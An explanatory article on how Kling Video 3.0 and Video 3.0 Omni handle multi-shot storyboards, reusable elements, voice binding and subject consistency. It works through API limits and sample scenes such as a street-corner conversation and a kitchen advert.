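# Multi-shot storyboarding and subject consistency in Kling Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni

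## What are Kling Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni?

Kling Video 3.0 and Kling Video 3.0 Omni are AI models that generate videos with speech and sound from text, images and other reference material. The Chinese company Kling AI, a subsidiary of Kuaishou Technology, launched them in February 2026. Each run of either model, called a generation, produces a clip of 3 to 15 seconds. The clip can be one continuous shot or cut between up to six shots, like a scene in a film. Users can supply reference material to keep a person, object or place looking the same from shot to shot.

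Kling 4.0 replaced the 3.0 generation of models on 15 October 2026, according to *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线* (杨亮, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni remain in use. Adobe's help page *Generate videos using Kling*, dated November 2026, describes both as options in the Firefly video editor.

### Who makes them and when they appeared

Kuaishou, which runs a short-video and livestreaming app in China, launched Kling in June 2024. In July 2026, the Kling business raised $2.8 billion in its first outside funding round, from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to 杨宸 in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Kuaishou still holds a majority of the shares, but Kling now has its own offices and team.

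Kling AI announced the 3.0 models on 4 February 2026 in a post on X under the slogan "Everyone a Director". ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* reproduces part of the post. A press release from Beijing on 5 February (Kling AI, 2026) named four models: Video 3.0, Video 3.0 Omni, and two still-image models, Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni. Kling AI's parent company, Kuaishou, issued its own version in Hong Kong on 6 February, *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026), with mostly the same wording. Kling AI published a user guide for each video model that same day. Press coverage often uses "Kling 3.0" loosely, to mean either the whole series or Video 3.0 alone.

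At first, only subscribers to Ultra, Kling's top paid tier, could use the models. Kling AI promised public access "soon" but gave no date.

Kling 3.0 most likely became generally available in early March 2026, though the evidence is thin. gentic.news' *Kling AI Video Platform Goes Global* (2026), dated 4 March, reported that Kling 3.0 had become available worldwide together with Motion Control 3.0, a tool that transfers movement from a reference video to a character. That report is based on a third party's post on X. *Why You Need Kling Motion Control 3.0 In Your Workflow*, from Higgsfield, a company that offers Kling's tools on its own platform, gives it some support by dating the motion tool to 5 March. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* confirms that the series launched in February 2026 but gives no date for the wider release.

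### Prompts, shots and cuts

A video generator makes a clip from a text prompt, a written description of what the video should show. The prompt can be one line or several paragraphs, and it can describe the people, setting, lighting, camera movement and speech.

A shot is a stretch of video from one continuous camera view, though the camera may travel a long way during it. In one sample prompt in Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), a single shot follows an office worker out of a lift, past her colleagues, to the coat rack and on to her desk, where she drinks some tea. A hard cut is an instant change from one shot to the next. Films also use gradual transitions, such as dissolves and fades, but on-screen conversations mostly use hard cuts.

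A start frame is an image that the creator uploads as the first frame of the clip, and the model continues the action from there. Because the image already shows the people, their clothes, their positions and the camera framing, the text prompt only has to describe what happens next.

### The trouble with making shots one at a time

A scene that Kling AI printed in its other guide, Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), makes a convenient example. Two people, Mike and Cindy, sit facing each other on an old green train. The scene opens with these three shots:

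1. For one second, both of them are in view on their seats.
2. For two seconds, the camera is close on Cindy's profile. She looks out of the window and asks where they are going.
3. For three seconds, the camera is close on Mike's face. He answers that it is summer all year round there.

A film crew would put two actors in a carriage and shoot their conversation from three positions. Cindy would look the same in every shot because the same woman would play her. The crew would still have to watch for changes such as a moved cup or an open collar, but not for changes in her face.

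Suppose instead that a creator writes three text prompts and runs the model three times. The second prompt asks for a young woman on a train with her chin on her hand. Countless women fit that description, so the model generates a different woman from the one in the first video. The train has the same problem, because "an old green train" doesn't specify the pattern on the seats, the shape of the windows or the countryside outside. Each run generates these details without access to the previous video.

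Longer descriptions help only up to a point, and words are a poor way to specify a particular face. In another of its sample scenes, a conversation on the terrace of a villa, Kling AI describes a woman's blue and white striped short-sleeved shirt, khaki shorts, brown belt and bare feet. Even this detailed description leaves out the width of the stripes, and it leaves her face almost entirely unspecified, since the prompt describes her only as young and white.

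Start frames help more, but they move some of the work to an image generator or editor. To begin the second shot from a picture, the creator first needs a close-up of Cindy in which she already matches the woman in the first shot. A single picture also shows only one view. Kling AI posted two versions of a clip in which the camera moves round to the front of a girl, who then lifts her head and smiles. One was made from a start frame alone, and the other also used reference images of her. The comparison makes sense only because a start frame can leave out part of a person's appearance, which the model then has to make up.

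Sound adds to the difficulty. Both Kling models can generate speech and other sound together with the picture, which is called native audio. In the full version of the train scene, Cindy speaks again in the fourth shot. If that shot is generated separately, her voice may change along with her face. The rumble of the train may change too, and a jump in background noise at a cut is easy to hear.

The creator then still has to trim the clips, line up the sound and assemble the scene by hand in an editing program. Each generation with these models also lasts at least three seconds. The three opening shots need only six seconds of video, but generating them separately would produce at least nine, and the creator would discard at least a third of it. If one shot looks wrong beside its neighbours, the creator has to generate it again and hope for a better match. Unintended changes like this in a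 subject's appearance, between shots or between clips, are called drift.

Kling AI's solution is to generate the whole conversation at once. The full train scene has five shots and lasts ten seconds, so it fits in one generation. Kling AI's guide to Video 3.0 presents this as the end of "tedious cutting and editing". *可灵3.0系列模型正式上线 真实感和叙事能力全面升级*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes consistency as a problem that has long troubled the industry and reports that creators no longer need to splice fragments together. Both claims hold at best for scenes of up to 15 seconds, because a longer scene needs more than one clip and the clips still have to be joined.

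### Which model is for what

The two models overlap a great deal and are easiest to tell apart by what a creator starts with. Video 3.0 suits someone with a text prompt or a start frame, while Omni suits someone who has a collection of references and wants to mix them. Video 3.0 is the upgrade of Kling's Video 2.6, and Omni is the upgrade of Video O1, an earlier model for working from references.

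Kling AI says that images, videos, elements and text all count as prompts in Omni. An element is a reusable saved subject, such as a person, an animal, a product or a costume, built from several images or a short video and sometimes with a voice attached. The creator refers to each item by name in the text. One of Kling AI's samples combines two boxers with a picture of a rooftop, then describes a fight between them in five shots totalling 13 seconds. The picture supplies the look of the rooftop, and the prompt specifies a wide view of the boxers facing each other at its centre. The model has to compose this opening image itself, whereas a start frame would have provided it.

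For the train scene, a creator with a good still of Mike and Cindy in their carriage could upload it to Video 3.0 and describe the conversation. A creator with phone footage of two actors and a separate photograph of a carriage would do better with Omni. Kling AI's own version of the scene uses Omni, with a short video for each person and one reference image.

This division is a matter of emphasis, since Omni also works from text alone or from a start frame, and Video 3.0 also accepts elements, which the creator attaches to the start frame. The launch publicity made the models sound more different than they are. In the Beijing press release, Kling AI credited Omni with a storyboard feature that lets users set the length, framing and camera movement of each shot, and credited Video 3.0 only with understanding multi-shot instructions. But according to the user guides, published a day later,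 both models have the mode in which a creator sets the content and length of each shot. Someone who relied on the press release alone could therefore pay for the wrong model or choose one for the wrong reason.

### Two claims that often travel together

Kling's publicity promises that, in scenes like the one on the train, the model can cut from shot to shot within a single clip and keep a person or place the same across those cuts, which is usually called subject consistency. The marketing often treats these two abilities as one. The Beijing and Hong Kong press releases carry almost identical paragraphs about Omni, under a heading about storyboarding in Beijing and one about "Ultimate Consistency" in Hong Kong. Adobe's page about the Kling models offers up to six consecutive shots from one prompt and, in the next sentence, characters, props and settings that stay the same throughout.

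The model can succeed at storyboarding and fail at subject consistency, or the reverse. It might deliver all three shots of the train conversation at the right lengths and with clean cuts, but give Mike a different jacket in the third. Or it might keep both faces consistent but swing the camera from Cindy to Mike where the creator asked for a cut.

Kling AI's post on X, whose fuller wording appears in No Film School's *Kling 3.0 Announced As the AI Video Model Slop Wars Continue*, lists subject consistency and multi-shot storyboarding separately. "Superb Consistency" is one point, and "customizable multi-shots" come under another. Kling AI's samples also separate the two. In one, an office worker walks from the lift to her desk. An element is attached to keep her appearance stable, but the prompt forbids cuts, so the clip doesn't show whether her appearance would stay the same after one.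 Another sample asks for four shots inside a truck: the driver in profile, the driver from the front, his hands on the wheel, and a worn photograph of a child on the passenger seat. Kling AI lists no reference image for that clip, so keeping the driver's face the same in the first two shots depends entirely on their being generated together.

Producing the shots in a single generation plausibly helps keep a subject consistent, since the model can fit one shot to another. The launch samples show that consistent results are possible, but they are weak evidence of how much this method helps. Kling AI chose the samples, and neither guide gives the number of attempts behind them or the share of clips in which a face changed. Creators can check the claim about cutting more easily, because they only need to see whether a cut is there. Consistency is harder to judge because a face can stay recognisable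 while the hairline moves, and two viewers may disagree about whether that matters.

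## How does a creator direct several shots in one clip?

The controls work the same way in both 3.0 models. The Multi-Shot switch allows cuts in the clip, and Custom Multi-Shot lets the creator plan those cuts instead of leaving them to the model. The creator describes almost everything else about a shot in the text prompt, including the framing and who speaks.

### Who plans the cuts

With Multi-Shot off, the model generates a single shot by default. In its own samples of long takes, Kling AI also requests a single shot in the prompt. For example, a prompt about someone who finds a lost baby dinosaur among plaster statues asks for "a single unbroken shot with no edited transitions". Such a phrase is easy to add and may help when the rest of the prompt describes several views.

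With Multi-Shot on, the model uses the prompt to determine where to cut, how to frame each shot and when to change the camera angle. The terrace conversation mentioned earlier is one of Kling AI's samples for this mode. In the prompt, the couple exchange four lines of dialogue. It specifies a zoom-in at the start and a close-up of the man when he first replies, but gives no camera instruction for the last two lines. There, the model could cut back to the woman, show both people at the table or keep the same shot.

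Turning the switch on doesn't guarantee a cut. According to Kling AI, the model may still generate a single shot if that suits the scene better. In the prompt next to the terrace scene, a man in a restaurant orders seafood pasta and a steak, then looks up and asks about drinks. One person is doing one thing in one place, so a single shot would work well. A creator who wants a cut when he looks up is better off specifying it than leaving it to the model.

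Custom Multi-Shot is for that case. It lets the creator set the number of shots and the content and length of each, and is available only when Multi-Shot is on. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Multi-Shot* (2026), a guide on the company's blog, recommends the automatic mode for trying out ideas quickly and the custom mode for professional work. It is probably more useful to choose based on whether anything has to happen at a particular time. For example, an advertiser who needs the product in close-up for the last three seconds needs the custom mode, even for an amateur advertisement.

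Adobe's Firefly offers the same choice in reverse order. Its Multi-shot toggle opens a list of shots for the creator to fill in, and a second toggle, Auto, lets the model set the number of shots and their lengths, according to Adobe's help page.

### The rules for a custom plan

The exact limits appear in the documentation for Kling's API (application programming interface), which developers use to send requests to the models from their own software. Kling AI's *Omni-Video*, the API reference page for Omni, lists a setting called `multi_shot` and another called `shot_type`, which takes the value `intelligence` or `customize`. These match the controls in the app:

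| Control in the app | `multi_shot` | `shot_type` | Text the model works from | Who plans the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Shot off | false | not used | One prompt of up to 2,500 characters | Nobody (one shot by default) |
| Multi-Shot on | true | `intelligence` | One prompt of up to 2,500 characters | The model |
| Custom Multi-Shot on | true | `customize` | A separate prompt for each shot | The creator |

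A custom plan has to meet four conditions:

- It contains between one and six shots.
- The text for each shot is at most 512 characters long.
- Each shot lasts at least one second.
- The lengths of the shots add up exactly to the length of the clip, which can be anything from 3 to 15 seconds.

Kling AI's *Image to Video*, the reference page for making clips from an image with Video 3.0, gives the same limits. Alibaba Cloud's *Kling*, written for developers who use the models through Alibaba's servers, adds that lengths must be whole seconds and that the system cuts off any text beyond 512 characters. Kling AI's samples usually put the dialogue at the end of a shot's text, so if the description is too long, the dialogue is cut first.

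Because each shot must last a whole number of seconds, a three-second clip can have at most three shots, and a six-shot clip must last at least six seconds. Six shots in the longest possible clip average two and a half seconds each. The whole-second rule also makes the timing of cuts coarse. The clips run at 24 frames per second, and a film editor can move a cut by a single frame, but a creator can only move it in steps of 24 frames when revising a plan in this API.

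Unless the request to Omni specifies otherwise, the API uses the older Video O1 model, makes the clip five seconds long and leaves out the sound. For a timed conversation, a developer would therefore have to set the model, the total length and the sound as well as the shots.

Kling AI's Omni page contradicts itself about the main prompt, describing it as invalid whenever `multi_shot` is true but requiring it for the `intelligence` setting. Alibaba Cloud's explanation makes more sense: the model uses the main prompt under `intelligence` and ignores it under `customize`.

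Kling AI's blog guide recommends describing the setting, characters and visual style before breaking the scene into shots. In automatic mode, that description can go at the top of the single prompt. A custom plan sent through the API has no shared space for it, so it has to go into the individual shots. Kling AI's truck sample, for example, repeats "cinematic handheld" in all four shots. The repetition uses up characters but makes it clearer that the style applies to the whole clip.

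The model allows up to six shots in one clip, but some other platforms' interfaces limit creators to five. Kling AI gives the limit as six in its API documentation and blog guide, and its launch samples include a six-shot plan. Creators can add up to five shots according to Adobe's help page and *Kling V3*, a help page from Scenario, another platform that offers the model. Adobe's wording might mean five shots in addition to the one already there, which would also make six. A creator who needs a sixth shot can use Kling's own app or API.

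### A conversation on a street corner

Kling AI's Omni guide includes a five-shot plan that uses all 15 seconds. A man and a woman, each supplied as an element, talk on a street corner late at night. The shots last 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 seconds.

| Shot | Time in the clip | What the text fixes | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 s | Wide shot of a neon-lit corner with wet pavement. The man leans on a red phone booth, smoking, with strong motion blur. | Where the booth stands in the frame, and whether the woman is visible yet |
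| 2 | 3–5 s | Close-up of the man's profile, half in shadow. He looks down and asks whether she still hasn't decided which road to take. | Which side of his face the camera shows, and what is behind him |
| 3 | 5–9 s | Close-up of the woman's lips and swaying earrings. She flips a coin and says she has heard of a place where people never ask for directions. | Whether the coin is in view, and whether she flips it before or during the line |
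| 4 | 9–12 s | Mid-shot of the man. He smiles in self-mockery, breathes out smoke that hides his face, and says a place like that must be lonely. | How thick the smoke is, and whether the woman is in the frame |
| 5 | 12–15 s | Long shot of the two facing each other, with blurred headlights between them. The city noise drops to silence and they fade into the glow. | How far apart they stand, and when the noise starts to drop |

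The text specifies the framing, the action and the speaker, and each of the four shots after the first opens with "Cut to" to request a hard cut. It doesn't specify any camera movement, so the model could hold the camera still for all five shots or push slowly towards the man in the first. The wet pavement and the phone booth appear only in the text for shot 1, so the model also has to maintain the setting in the later shots without further description.

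Shot 3 combines a coin flip with a view close enough to show only lips and earrings, which leaves no room for the hand. The model has to widen the view, move the coin up to the woman's face, or leave the flip out of sight. If the coin matters to the story, the creator would do better to give it its own shot or ask for a view from the waist up.

The shot lengths need the same kind of check. In English, the man's question in shot 2 is eight words long, and he has two seconds to look down and ask it. Four words a second is fast for ordinary conversation. Giving the shot a third second would help, but it would bring the total to 16 seconds, one more than the maximum, so another shot would have to be a second shorter.

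Shot 1 is the best one to shorten because nobody speaks in it. The plan becomes 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3 seconds. Only the cut between shots 1 and 2 moves, from 3 seconds to 2 seconds into the clip, and the later shots keep their timing. Taking the second from shot 5 instead would also give a valid plan, of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2 seconds, but shots 3, 4 and 5 would all start a second later, and the final fade would have to fit into two seconds.

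A shorter clip is easier to change. In the train scene, Mike has only three seconds to say 15 words, so he has to speak even faster. But the whole clip lasts only ten seconds, so the creator can give Mike's shot five seconds and raise the total to 12 without changing the other four shots. Likewise, if a creator shortens one shot and leaves the rest alone, the total has to come down too.

Kling AI's samples also include a plan that gives each shot's start and end times instead of its length. It divides a ten-second scene beside metal lockers into five shots, from 0 to 2 seconds, 2 to 4 seconds and so on. This format is convenient for matching a shot to music but harder to revise, because lengthening one shot usually means rewriting the times of all the later ones.

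### Dialogue and voice-over

Films usually show a conversation with shot-reverse-shot, in which the camera cuts from one speaker to the other and back. In a custom plan, the creator can do this by giving each line of dialogue its own shot, as the street corner and train scenes do. In the automatic mode, the creator writes the lines in order, describes what each person does while speaking, and lets the model place the cuts.

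The two people also have to look in directions that make them seem to face each other, which film-makers call matching the eye-line. Kling AI's *Kling Video 3.0 Director Mode* (2026), another tutorial on the company's blog, claims that the model keeps the eye-line correct. The API has no separate setting for it, so the creator can only influence it through the text. The train prompt opens with Mike and Cindy face to face, and later has each of them look at the other. The street corner prompt gives less guidance, because the man looks down in shot 2, the woman's eyes may be out of view in shot 3, and the text doesn't place the two opposite each other until the last shot.

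Kling AI also mentions cross-cutting, which alternates between events happening in different places at the same time. A custom plan can do this by, for example, showing a runner in shots 1 and 3 and a departing train in shots 2 and 4. Each return to a place takes another shot, so cross-cutting quickly uses up the six available.

The prompt also has to make clear who says what. Kling AI's plainest example is a family of four watching television, or something like it, in their living room. The prompt sets out their reactions like a script, with a label, a tone of voice and then the line:

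- Mom, softly and in surprise, says she didn't expect this plot.
- Dad agrees in a low, calm voice.
- The boy is excited about the twist.
- The girl nods along and speaks with enthusiasm.

The labels are the main way to tell who is speaking here, because any of the four people could plausibly say any of the lines. "He" and "she" are enough on the street corner, where there is one man and one woman, but "he" would be ambiguous in a conversation between two brothers. If the characters have no names, a visible feature can identify them. In a sample set outside a bakery in Madrid, Kling AI identifies one tourist by his grey hoodie and the shop clerk by his white hair. It also repeats "in Spanish" for each speaker, which is sensible because one of them could easily answer in another language.

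In the image-to-video API, a developer can also connect a person to a voice by listing up to two voices and putting the chosen voice's numbered tag directly after the speaker in the prompt. Kling AI recommends keeping sentences with these tags simple. Because of the two-voice limit, the developer could choose voices for only two of the four family members.

Voice-over is speech from someone who isn't talking on screen, such as a narrator. Kling AI's sample is an advertisement for a perfume bottle by a window in Paris. The prompt alternates between camera moves and lines of narration. The camera moves in over rose petals, then circles the bottle, then pulls back for the last line. The word "Voiceover" before each line marks it as narration. Only the first line describes the voice, as the slow, lazy voice of a French woman with a British accent, which leaves the intended sound unclear.

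A spoken sentence that continues over a cut is harder to write in a custom plan, because each piece of text belongs to one shot and no field covers sound across several shots. The perfume prompt avoids the problem by giving each view a complete line. A creator with one long sentence of narration could split it between two shots or use a single prompt in the automatic mode, where the cuts are less predictable.

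The prompt for the locker scene contains timing instructions that conflict. Goro makes a speech about a hamburger while the picture cuts from him to a young woman, Kaiko, and back. The prompt puts the whole 28-word speech in the last shot, which lasts two seconds. He can't say it in that time, so the speech presumably runs under the earlier shots too, including the one of Kaiko listening. But the prompt also specifies a close-up of his mouth forming the word "pop" between the sixth and eighth seconds, and "pop" is the fourth word of the speech. Goro would say it much too early if he started at the beginning of the clip, and waiting for the close-up would leave him about four seconds at most for the remaining 24 words. No steady speaking speed satisfies every instruction. The creator could find this out before paying for a generation by reading the dialogue aloud with a stopwatch.

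### Camera movement

Framing describes how much the camera shows and from where. Movement describes what the camera does during the shot, and a creator has to ask for it separately. Kling AI's six-shot plan for a ride through the snow gives both in most of its shots:

1. A low, wide view from behind, with the camera following the rider.
2. A low close-up of the wheel from the side.
3. The rider's own view, over the handlebars.
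4. A medium view from the front, with the camera moving backwards ahead of the rider.
5. A view from the side at eye level, with the camera keeping pace.
6. A high, wide view, with the camera rising as the rider heads deeper into the snow.

These directions are much more specific than those for the street corner. The text for shots 2 and 3 still doesn't specify the camera's movement, although a camera showing the rider's own view would almost have to move with the rider. The prompt describes the vehicle inconsistently, as a motorcycle in shots 2 and 4 and a snowmobile in shot 6. Kling AI supplied an image with this plan, which may have determined which vehicle appeared. Without an image, the model could change the vehicle partway through the clip and still be following the text.

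A creator can also time movements within a shot. In one 15-second sample, a woman in a green dress runs across a moonlit garden. The camera speeds up at the fourth second, moves closer at the eighth and comes alongside her face at the twelfth. These times appear only in the prompt text, whereas shot lengths in a custom plan have their own field. Kling AI nevertheless promises in its Director Mode tutorial that a character told to turn their head at the third second will do so, but it gives no measurements to support this.

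The image-to-video API has numerical camera controls, with values from −10 to 10 for movements such as panning and zooming, though not every Kling model supports them. These controls apply to the whole request. Each shot in a custom plan has only an order number, a text prompt and a length, so creators who want a different movement for each shot have to describe it in words.

### Start frames and end frames

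The documentation is most confusing about whether a multi-shot clip can start from an uploaded image. Both of Kling AI's API pages appear to rule it out. On the Omni page, turning on `multi_shot` excludes setting "the start & end frames", and the image-to-video page has a similar restriction. Yet Kling AI's snow ride combines an input image with six custom shots, and the image-to-video page includes a sample request that does the same, under the heading "Image to video with multi-shot".

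The restriction most likely applies to using a start frame and an end frame together, which Kling treats as a separate feature. A start frame alone works with several shots. Vercel gives developers access to many AI models, and its documentation, *Kling v3.0 Image-to-Video*, includes a request that combines a start frame with three shots of 4, 3 and 3 seconds. ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows out of connected blocks, has a block for Omni that requires a start frame and also accepts a plan for several shots. Its documentation excludes an end frame from such a plan. Adobe also offers a start frame for both models, along with its Multi-shot toggle.

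The evidence that a start frame works in a multi-shot clip is stronger for Video 3.0 than for Omni, because Kling AI's own examples confirm it only for Video 3.0. Its multi-shot example for Omni, a young couple in a café, uses two reference images, neither marked as a start frame, and the text of each shot mentions one of them. For Omni, the evidence comes from ComfyUI and Adobe, whose products have to send requests that Kling's system will accept.

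In its Director Mode tutorial, Kling AI advises creators to upload an end frame if they need a specific final shot, but according to the API pages, this can work only in a single-shot clip. In a multi-shot clip, creators have to describe the ending in the text of the last shot or, in Omni, mention a reference image there. Neither method controls the final image as exactly as an end frame would.

A start frame also has less influence on a clip with cuts than on one without, because it fixes only the opening of shot 1, and later shots may show a different person or place. Kling AI's sample request combines a single input image with prompts for two friends under a streetlight, a runner in a forest, a woman hugging a cat, a creaking door, a man slipping on a banana peel and a sunset. The API evidently doesn't require the shots to belong to the same scene, although Kling AI's *Cinematic AI video*,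 a page of advice for creators, recommends describing just one scene.

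## How are characters, objects and voices kept the same?

Kling keeps characters, objects and voices the same mainly through elements, which are reusable subjects. A creator builds an element once, saves it in the Element Library and can then use it in any number of clips.

### Two ways to build an element

One way is to upload still images. According to Kling AI's *Kling Element Library User Guide* (2026), an element takes two to four images. The main image should show the subject from the front, and the others add different angles or close-up details. The system then detects whether the subject is, for example, a character, an animal, an item, a costume or a scene, and the creator can correct a mistake. The creator also adds a name and a description. Kling AI's *Element*, the API page for building elements, limits the description to 100 characters, about one short sentence, so the images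 have to supply nearly all the detail.

The other way is to use a 3- to 8-second video of a single character. The creator can upload one or record it in Kling's phone app, which gives instructions for speaking and for showing several angles. The system takes both the person's appearance and their voice from the video. An uploaded video should also include several angles, because one filmed only from the front shows little more of the back of the person's head than a photograph does.

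Only realistic human figures can be made into elements from video, according to the API page. Other subjects, such as a dog, a cartoon character or a bottle of perfume, need images. In a Kling AI sample scene, the elements for a couple, Grace and Alan, come from videos, and the element for their Samoyed comes from three pictures.

A creator who has only one picture can ask Kling's O1 image model to generate the missing views. The model makes up details the picture doesn't show, such as the back of a jacket, but the creator can check them and reject them before paying for a video. Once the generated views are part of the element, every later clip starts from the same details.

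Building an element is free. The view generator costs 5 credits per use, but members get three free uses each day. The library holds 30 elements for non-members and up to 500 for Ultra members.

### Why several views help

In another of Kling AI's Omni samples, the camera circles once around a statue, which then moves its hand and speaks. Kling AI built the element for the statue from three images. With a single picture from the front, the model would have to invent the sides and back.

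Faces are especially hard to keep consistent because viewers notice small errors in them. *HarmoView* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes two typical failures when a model has only a frontal picture and the head turns far to one side. The model may generate facial structure unrelated to the person's. It may also project the frontal features onto the side view, which distorts the face or produces a generic one.

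A single view leaves out some details. *AnyID* (2026), a paper on preserving a person's identity in generated video, uses the example of Barack Obama, who has a mole on one side of his nose. A model given only a view of the other side has no information about the mole.

In *Identity-Consistent Video Generation under Large Facial-Angle Variations* (2026), going from one reference view to two made faces much more consistent, while a third view added only a little. This suggests that Kling's minimum of two images is sensible, and that a creator with good front and side views needn't worry much about finding two more, at least for a face.

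Using more views is easier to justify when the camera circles an object completely. *OmniShowcase* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two openly available models, Phantom and MAGREF, with one view of each subject and then with four. Four views gave better results on almost every measure. Even with four views, though, both models barely moved the camera around the subject, and the few new sides that came into view were incoherent. A third system, also given four views, added a second spout to a teapot partway through a clip.

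Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Subject Binding* (2026), an article on the company's blog, recommends a front view, a side view, a back view and a detail, and claims that these four images remove the guesswork. This claim is too strong because the set leaves out the other side and the top, and the model still has to infer a solid object from flat pictures. The experiments on the number of views used other models, so they support using several views but don't show how much a third or fourth image helps in Kling.

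Expressions are worth varying as well as angles. The AnyID paper also includes an example in which every reference picture of an actor had the same expression, and his facial movements in the video came out wrong. Adding a picture with the intended expression improved them significantly. If a character has to laugh in the scene, a picture of them laughing may be more useful than one of the back of their head. This is also a reason to build a speaking character from video, which can capture several expressions and angles.

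### Binding elements to a start frame

Video 3.0 allows up to three elements with a start frame, with or without an end frame. The creator uploads the frame, clicks an option to bind elements and picks them from the library. Each element must appear in one of the frames, according to the FAQ in the Element Library guide, although an earlier passage only recommends this.

The rule makes sense because a bound element is meant to add the parts of a subject that the start frame doesn't show. The element and the frame should agree. If the frame shows a woman in a raincoat and the element shows her in a T-shirt, the model gets conflicting information about her clothes.

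The rule also affects how a creator should open a multi-shot clip. An end frame probably can't be used with Multi-Shot, so every bound element has to be in the start frame. If the train conversation opened with a close-up of Cindy, the creator couldn't bind Mike, even though he speaks in a later shot. Opening with a wide view of both passengers avoids the problem.

Kling AI illustrates binding with the two clips of the smiling girl mentioned earlier. Both use the same start frame and prompt, but only one has an element, made from three images of her. The clip without the element could still look natural to someone who had never seen her, because the error is visible only when compared with her other pictures.

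This comparison shows the effect that Kling AI intends binding to have, but a single chosen pair can't show how often it occurs. Two generations from the same prompt can differ by chance, so some of the difference between the clips may not come from the element. Choosing the best result can also hide many failures. If binding worked in only one attempt out of five, someone who made ten attempts would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one good clip. A fairer comparison would repeat both versions many times and count how often the face matched the references.

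Like the office worker's walk, the clips have no cut, so they don't show whether the girl would look the same in the next shot. The blog article on subject binding has a second comparison with and without an element, but two examples are very few, and the company chose both.

### Mixing references in Omni

Omni accepts up to seven images and elements in total, or four if the creator also supplies a video, not counting the video. An element counts as one toward the limit however many images it contains, so seven elements with four images each would give the model 28 images, compared with seven if the creator supplied only separate images.

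These references don't have to appear in a start frame. The creator types "@" to choose an element and describes where it belongs in the scene. A character can therefore first appear in the third shot and still have a reference, which the binding rule in Video 3.0 doesn't allow.

The higher limit applies only when the clip has no start frame. With one, Omni allows three elements, just like Video 3.0, according to both Kling AI's API page and Alibaba Cloud. The choice is therefore between controlling the opening picture exactly and having room for more references:

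| What the creator supplies | Available in | Limit | Native audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start frame, with or without an end frame | Both models | 3 elements | Yes |
| Images and elements, but no start frame or video | Omni | 7 in total | Yes |
| A video with images and elements | Omni | 4 in total, plus the video | No |

Omni can edit the video in the last row, for example by changing someone's clothes. It can also use the video as a guide to camera movement or style, or as the starting point for a new shot that comes before or after it. In either case, the creator can't also use elements built from video. The creator can keep the supplied video's original sound, but the model won't generate new speech.

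It is sometimes better to use fewer references than the maximum. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Reference Workflows for Multi-Element Video* (2026) recommends giving each reference one clear purpose, such as defining a character, a product or the setting. If a picture of a room also shows a stranger on the sofa, it may be unclear whether the stranger should appear in the video. The prompt should then explain how the subjects interact and which shot each belongs to.

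Wang and colleagues found that when a scene includes several people, a model can blend their features and put the upper half of one face on the jaw of another. According to Kling AI, Omni keeps each character's features separate even in complex group scenes, but the company's guide gives no measurements. Mix-ups are harder to spot between people who look alike, such as two sisters, so a creator would have to compare the result closely with the references.

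### Voices and who says what

Creators can also attach a voice to a character element, which Kling calls voice binding. They can upload a recording, choose a voice from Kling's library or leave the character without one. If an element comes from a video in which the person speaks, the system creates a voice from that speech and attaches it automatically. The creator can replace it later.

Kling AI's Omni guide gives two different minimum lengths for an uploaded voice recording. The minimum is 3 seconds in the section on adding a voice to an element, but 5 seconds in the FAQ, which also gives a maximum of 30. Kling AI's Element Library guide and its article on subject binding also give 5 to 30 seconds, while its advice on native audio gives 3 seconds. The 3-second figure may have come from video elements, since the video can be that short. A recording of 5 to 30 seconds meets all of these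 requirements.

The recording should contain one person speaking at a moderate speed in a neutral, steady tone, without music or other voices. A neutral sample makes sense because the prompt can add emotion. If the sample were an angry speech, the system might reproduce the anger as part of the voice, and the character could sound angry even in calm scenes.

Kling AI advises against describing a bound voice again in the prompt. If the recording is high and light, a request for a deep voice conflicts with it. The prompt can still specify a whisper or a surprised tone, because these describe how the character delivers the line. The prompt also sets the language. Video 3.0 can generate speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It translates lines in any other language into English, so a character with a French voice sample won't speak French.

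The model also has to give each line of dialogue to the right character. It has to match the name beside the line to a person in the picture, then move that person's mouth and use their voice. With more characters, there are more people who could wrongly be given the line. Kling AI lists the ability to do this with three or more characters as an improvement over Video 2.6, and calls it "multi-character coreference". In linguistics, coreference means that different expressions, such as "Grace", "she" and "the woman on the sofa", refer to the same thing.

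In the living room scene described earlier, the model can use age and sex to tell Mom, Dad, the boy and the girl apart, but those clues would not help with four women in a choir. Elements connect a line to its speaker more directly, because a prompt such as "@Grace says" links the line to a saved face and voice. Video 3.0 could bind only three members of the family, while Omni could bind all four and still take three more references.

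Kling AI also advises keeping each line close to the speaker's name and keeping the speaker's face visible. In the fourth shot of its own street corner scene, however, the man speaks after breathing out smoke that hides his face. That may work well enough with only one man in the scene, and the smoke would also cover any errors in his lip movements. Hiding a speaker's face would be a poor choice in a conversation among three men. Kling AI doesn't report how often the model gives a line to the wrong person.

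### A kitchen scene with a teapot

Suppose an advertiser wants a 12-second scene in which two people, Lena and Omar, sit in a kitchen with a new teapot. The first shot shows them both at the table. Then a close-up shows Omar asking about the teapot, Lena answers as she pours, and the last shot shows only the teapot.

In Omni, the basic scene needs four references: an element for Lena, another for Omar, a third for the teapot and one image of the kitchen. That leaves three places. The camera faces one way for Omar and the other way for Lena, so a second image of the kitchen would be useful. The advertiser also adds a costume element for Lena's apron and an image of a poster for the wall. All seven places are now full:

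| Reference | How the advertiser supplies it | If a video is added |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Element from three photographs, with a voice recording | Keep, with new photographs of her in the apron |
| Omar | Element from a six-second video, with his own voice | Build again from photographs |
| Teapot | Element from four photographs | Keep |
| Kitchen, facing the window | One image | Combine with the other kitchen image |
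| Kitchen, facing the door | One image | Combine with the other kitchen image |
| Apron | Costume element from two photographs | Drop |
| Poster | One image | Drop and describe in the prompt |

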